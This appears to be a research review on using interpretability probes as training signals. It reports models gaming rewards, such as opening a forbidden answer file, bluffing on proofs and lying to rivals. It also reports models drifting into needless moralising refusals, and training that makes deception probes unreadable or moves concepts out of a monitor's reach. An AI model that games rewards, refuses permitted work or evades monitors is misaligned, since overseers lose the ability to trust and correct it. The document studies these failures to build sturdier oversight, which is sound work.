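Developers can also refit the probe during training so that it follows the concept if it moves. The essay predicts that this would make a method more effective but also more dangerous. Training would then push towards making the concept unreadable by any probe, rather than just getting past one.

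The essay also argues that an intervention need not withstand every possible pressure, because training tends to take the easiest way to a lower loss. If the model can do well by behaving as intended, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. It has to be very robust when defeating it is the only way to do well. The essay cites concept ablation fine-tuning as some evidence for this. In BLOCK-EM, however, misalignment returned with longer training even though the model could have learned the narrow task without becoming misaligned, so an intervention may be strong enough early in training but not later.

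### Cheating in a number game

Fel and colleagues compared the uses of a probe in a game where Qwen3.5-9B combines numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target. The target is always the lowest number in that range, but nobody tells the model this. A second file contains the target, and the prompt forbids opening it. The model can earn the full reward by cheating or, as intended, by noticing the pattern.

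Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a reading of forbidden tool use from the reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is how far the highest reading in attempt $i$ lies above the average for its group, in standard deviations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cheating nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. A penalty based on a random direction didn't help.

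These results don't depend on the probe, because a log records whether the model opened the file. The change also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened that file in 30% of puzzles, the model trained without a penalty in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%. In this case, training on a reading of internals changed the system's behaviour.

Passing gradients through the probe had little effect on the cheating but made the probe much less accurate. With gradients, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance, after 150 updates. Without them, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 on every version of the model.

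*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites this work for the claim that a probe stays "largely reliable" if no gradient passes through its score. That is accurate but generous, since a fall from 0.98 to about 0.88 means roughly six times as many errors. Fel and colleagues also tested the probes on attempts that the original model wrote and the trained models only read. This test shows that a trained model still represents another model's cheating in a way the probes can detect, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch any new form of cheating by the trained model itself.

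### Harmful answers

In a second experiment, the probe's score was the main training signal, and there was no separate task reward. Fel and colleagues trained two language models on harmful requests, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. They compared two methods, one that passed gradients through a probe and one that used a frozen copy's reading as the reward.

| Model and training | Harm score | Harmless requests answered | AUROC of the original probe |
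|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, frozen copy's reading as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, frozen copy's reading as reward | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The two methods also used different kinds of probe, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients. A further test took the probe that had failed when gradients passed through it and used its score only as a reward. Its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. Adding a gradient through a probe to another training objective reduced the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. These results suggest that gradients through a probe are worse than rewards, though each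 setting had only one run. A commenter under the essay had expected the opposite, because a model trained with rewards might learn to avoid many probes instead of just one.

Even with the frozen copy, the model's answers became more cautious, as the table shows. With much longer training, they turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law in the model's output instead of its activations.

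Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. They acknowledge that longer training can degrade the original probe even with a frozen scoring model, and that nobody knows whether the favourable results will hold for the largest models.

### Whether the concept or only the reading is gone

When a probe fails after training, the concept may have disappeared from the network, or it may have moved to where the probe can't read it. Fel and colleagues propose five checks, each of which changes more of the original monitor:

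1. Use the original probe unchanged.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at that layer.
4. Look in another layer.
5. Have a different model judge the input or output.

If the original probe fails but a new linear one works, the concept can still be read linearly and only the original reading is lost. This happened in the harmful-answer models. After 50 updates with gradients through the probe, new linear probes still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, whether or not the researchers had refitted the training probe during training. In the longer runs, nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than linear ones. The fifth check cannot show whether the trained model still represents the concept, because the reading comes from a different network.

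In a small artificial network, frequent refitting had the effect feared in the essay. During training, the researchers repeatedly deleted the direction that encoded an unwanted quantity, refitting the direction as they went. When they refitted it every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe could still explain at least 90% of the variation in the quantity. When they refitted it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. The network was also still using the quantity, since its accuracy was 0.80 and it could have reached only 0.652 without it.

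One commenter argued that refitting posed no special danger, because a concept that had so far moved only linearly would probably continue to do so. Results from the artificial network show that this depends on how often developers refit. Large language models may behave differently, and the published runs on them are short.

Fitting a new probe also requires labels, which developers can take from the log in the number game. If a model deceived people in a way that no log or judge revealed, developers would have no correct labels, as with the diamond and the looped camera footage. A new probe's success on visible cheating is therefore only limited evidence that a new probe would detect hidden cheating.

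### Probes that training never used

Probes can also fail when they play no part in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning never optimised against the probe, yet the probe's average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 outside the domain of the training task. Bottman and Oblomkov report from the same study that probes refitted for that domain could still distinguish cheating code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

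Jayabahu shows that a probe can score below 0.5 because of the examples used to fit it, even if the model has not learned to hide the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe fitted only on those conversations might have learned either one, just as a probe for the coin in CoinRun might have learned the wall.

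With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on allies alone averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them.

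The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy of the input. In a harder version, where models had to infer the bit, none deceived reliably. Jayabahu doesn't claim to explain the results of Taufeeque and colleagues. The experiment shows only that a score below chance isn't enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth.

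Refitting a probe can also make it worse, which complicates the advice to refit after training. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 system prompts without changing its weights, and refitted a probe on conversations with allies for each prompt. On conversations with rivals, the refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on allies. Someone who checked only the honest conversations with allies could have replaced a working probe with one that mostly ranked true and false the wrong way round on rivals.

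Bottman and Oblomkov studied a probe fitted before reinforcement learning and left unchanged. Their model had to say whether a statement could be derived from given facts and rules. If it answered yes, it received a guaranteed reward, even without a valid proof. If it answered no, it was rewarded only if a program accepted its list of everything that could be derived. When the guaranteed reward was too attractive, the model learned to bluff by answering yes.

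In ten models that had learned to bluff, the old probe still separated derivable from underivable statements with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But training had raised the scores of the underivable statements past the probe's original cutoff, so the probe classified 55–98% of them as derivable. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can remain high when every score rises. A monitor using the original cutoff would have missed most of the bluffs unless someone had reset the cutoff using labelled examples. In the models that ended training honest, the original cutoff still gave 91–99.6% accuracy. These results come from one three-billion-parameter model and one artificial task.

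### Successor models

Developers often train a new model from an existing one and would like to reuse the existing model's probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes for harmful requests from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos applied them unchanged to chat models and to "distilled" models, which had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. Both the harmless and the harmful test prompts used alarming words, as in requests about killing a computer process or killing a person.

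The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Geometry partly explains why the change was so small. If the direction rotates by an angle $\theta$ towards activations that don't affect the probe's score, the probe still captures a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups, which is 82% even at 35°. The measured share for the distilled models was higher, at 88–98%.

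Fel and colleagues found something similar in their harmful-answer experiment. When they used a frozen copy's reading as the reward, the direction for harmfulness in Mistral rotated by about 50°, but the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A probe can therefore still work after a large change in the network's representation. Passing gradients through the probe is more damaging because it changes the activations along the direction that the probe reads.

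Tsatsos's results are only weak evidence about reinforcement learning. He excluded the models he found that had been trained by reinforcement learning alone, because they had barely changed from their base models. His probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests in a second collection chosen to sound harmful. So a probe can transfer very well to a changed model and still respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

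### Penalising use instead of presence

A penalty on a concept's presence gives training a reason to remove the concept or make it unreadable. Fel and colleagues also penalise a model for relying on a concept. A system that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, for example, but its score should not depend on it. If $s(z)$ is the system's output, $z$ its activations and $v$ the direction for the concept, two possible penalties are

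$$(\nabla s \cdot v)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big[(\nabla s \cdot v)(z \cdot v)\big]^2$$

The first is zero only if small changes along $v$ don't affect the output. The second is also zero if $z \cdot v = 0$, so the network can make it zero by no longer representing the concept along $v$.

The researchers tested both penalties on an image classifier trained on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds always over land. Without a penalty, the classifier was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. With either penalty applied at the last layer, accuracy on the worst combination rose to at least 93%. Developers could still read the background with the original probe under the first penalty, where it worked almost perfectly, but under the second its accuracy fell towards chance.

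The result depends on the layer and the task. At an intermediate layer of the same classifier, the original probe still worked under both penalties. The second penalty also kept a language model from becoming more sycophantic during preference training, without losing the training's other gains. The original sycophancy probe's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe scored perfectly.

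Making a system rely on a chosen concept would be more useful for grounding a goal. In a small example, Fel and colleagues trained a dog classifier to use the tongue when it was visible and the ears otherwise. This rule governs what the classifier's decision depends on, but tongues and ears are much easier to identify than a person's well-being.

### Keeping beliefs out of reach of the reward

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different kind of system could avoid the problem. His example is compassion. People can feel distressed because they believe a friend is suffering, even when they can't see or hear the friend. On his account, the brain's reward system responds to a belief inside a learned world model, so the reward is based on a reading of the brain's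 internals.

He thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simple version, $B$ stands for the weights that produce beliefs and $D$ for the weights that assign them a value:

$$\Delta B = -\eta\,\nabla_B L_{\text{prediction}} \qquad\qquad \Delta D = -\eta\,\nabla_D L_{\text{value}}(r)$$

Here $L_{\text{prediction}}$ measures errors in predicting the world, $L_{\text{value}}$ measures errors in predicting the reward $r$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The reward depends on beliefs but appears only in the update for desires. If someone believes a friend is in pain, the unpleasant reward can change what they want to do about it, but it doesn't directly train them to believe the friend is well. In a language model, the same training usually changes all the weights.

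Byrnes corrected this argument on 13 February 2026. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off a deception probe and one that doesn't. If the system happened to try the second plan, the reward would make it more common, even though prediction errors would not push the system towards it and the reward would not directly create it. A plan that only partly avoided the probe might also earn some reward, and the system could improve it step by step. Byrnes still considers this design less obviously doomed than the same method in a language model, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs that the probe reads.

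A commenter suggested that compassion works because the brain reads other people's feelings very robustly. Byrnes doubted this. He gave the example of autistic adults who, he thinks, avoid eye contact because their reaction to it is overwhelming, but who can still understand that someone is angry. Their belief is accurate, but they have learned to avoid situations in which it triggers the reaction.

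Another proposal in the discussion was to use gradient routing so that rewards based on internals would update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable. A frozen copy, which the reward can't change, achieves some of the same separation.

But Byrnes's system would go on learning about the world, while a frozen copy would not. If the model in training learned a form of deception that the copy could not recognise, the copy would give texts that used it a good score, and training would make them more common. Updating the copy would help it recognise new cases, but developers would then have to find the concept again in a changed network, as they would after an ontological crisis. They would also have to check that training on the old reading had not changed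 what the new copy represents.
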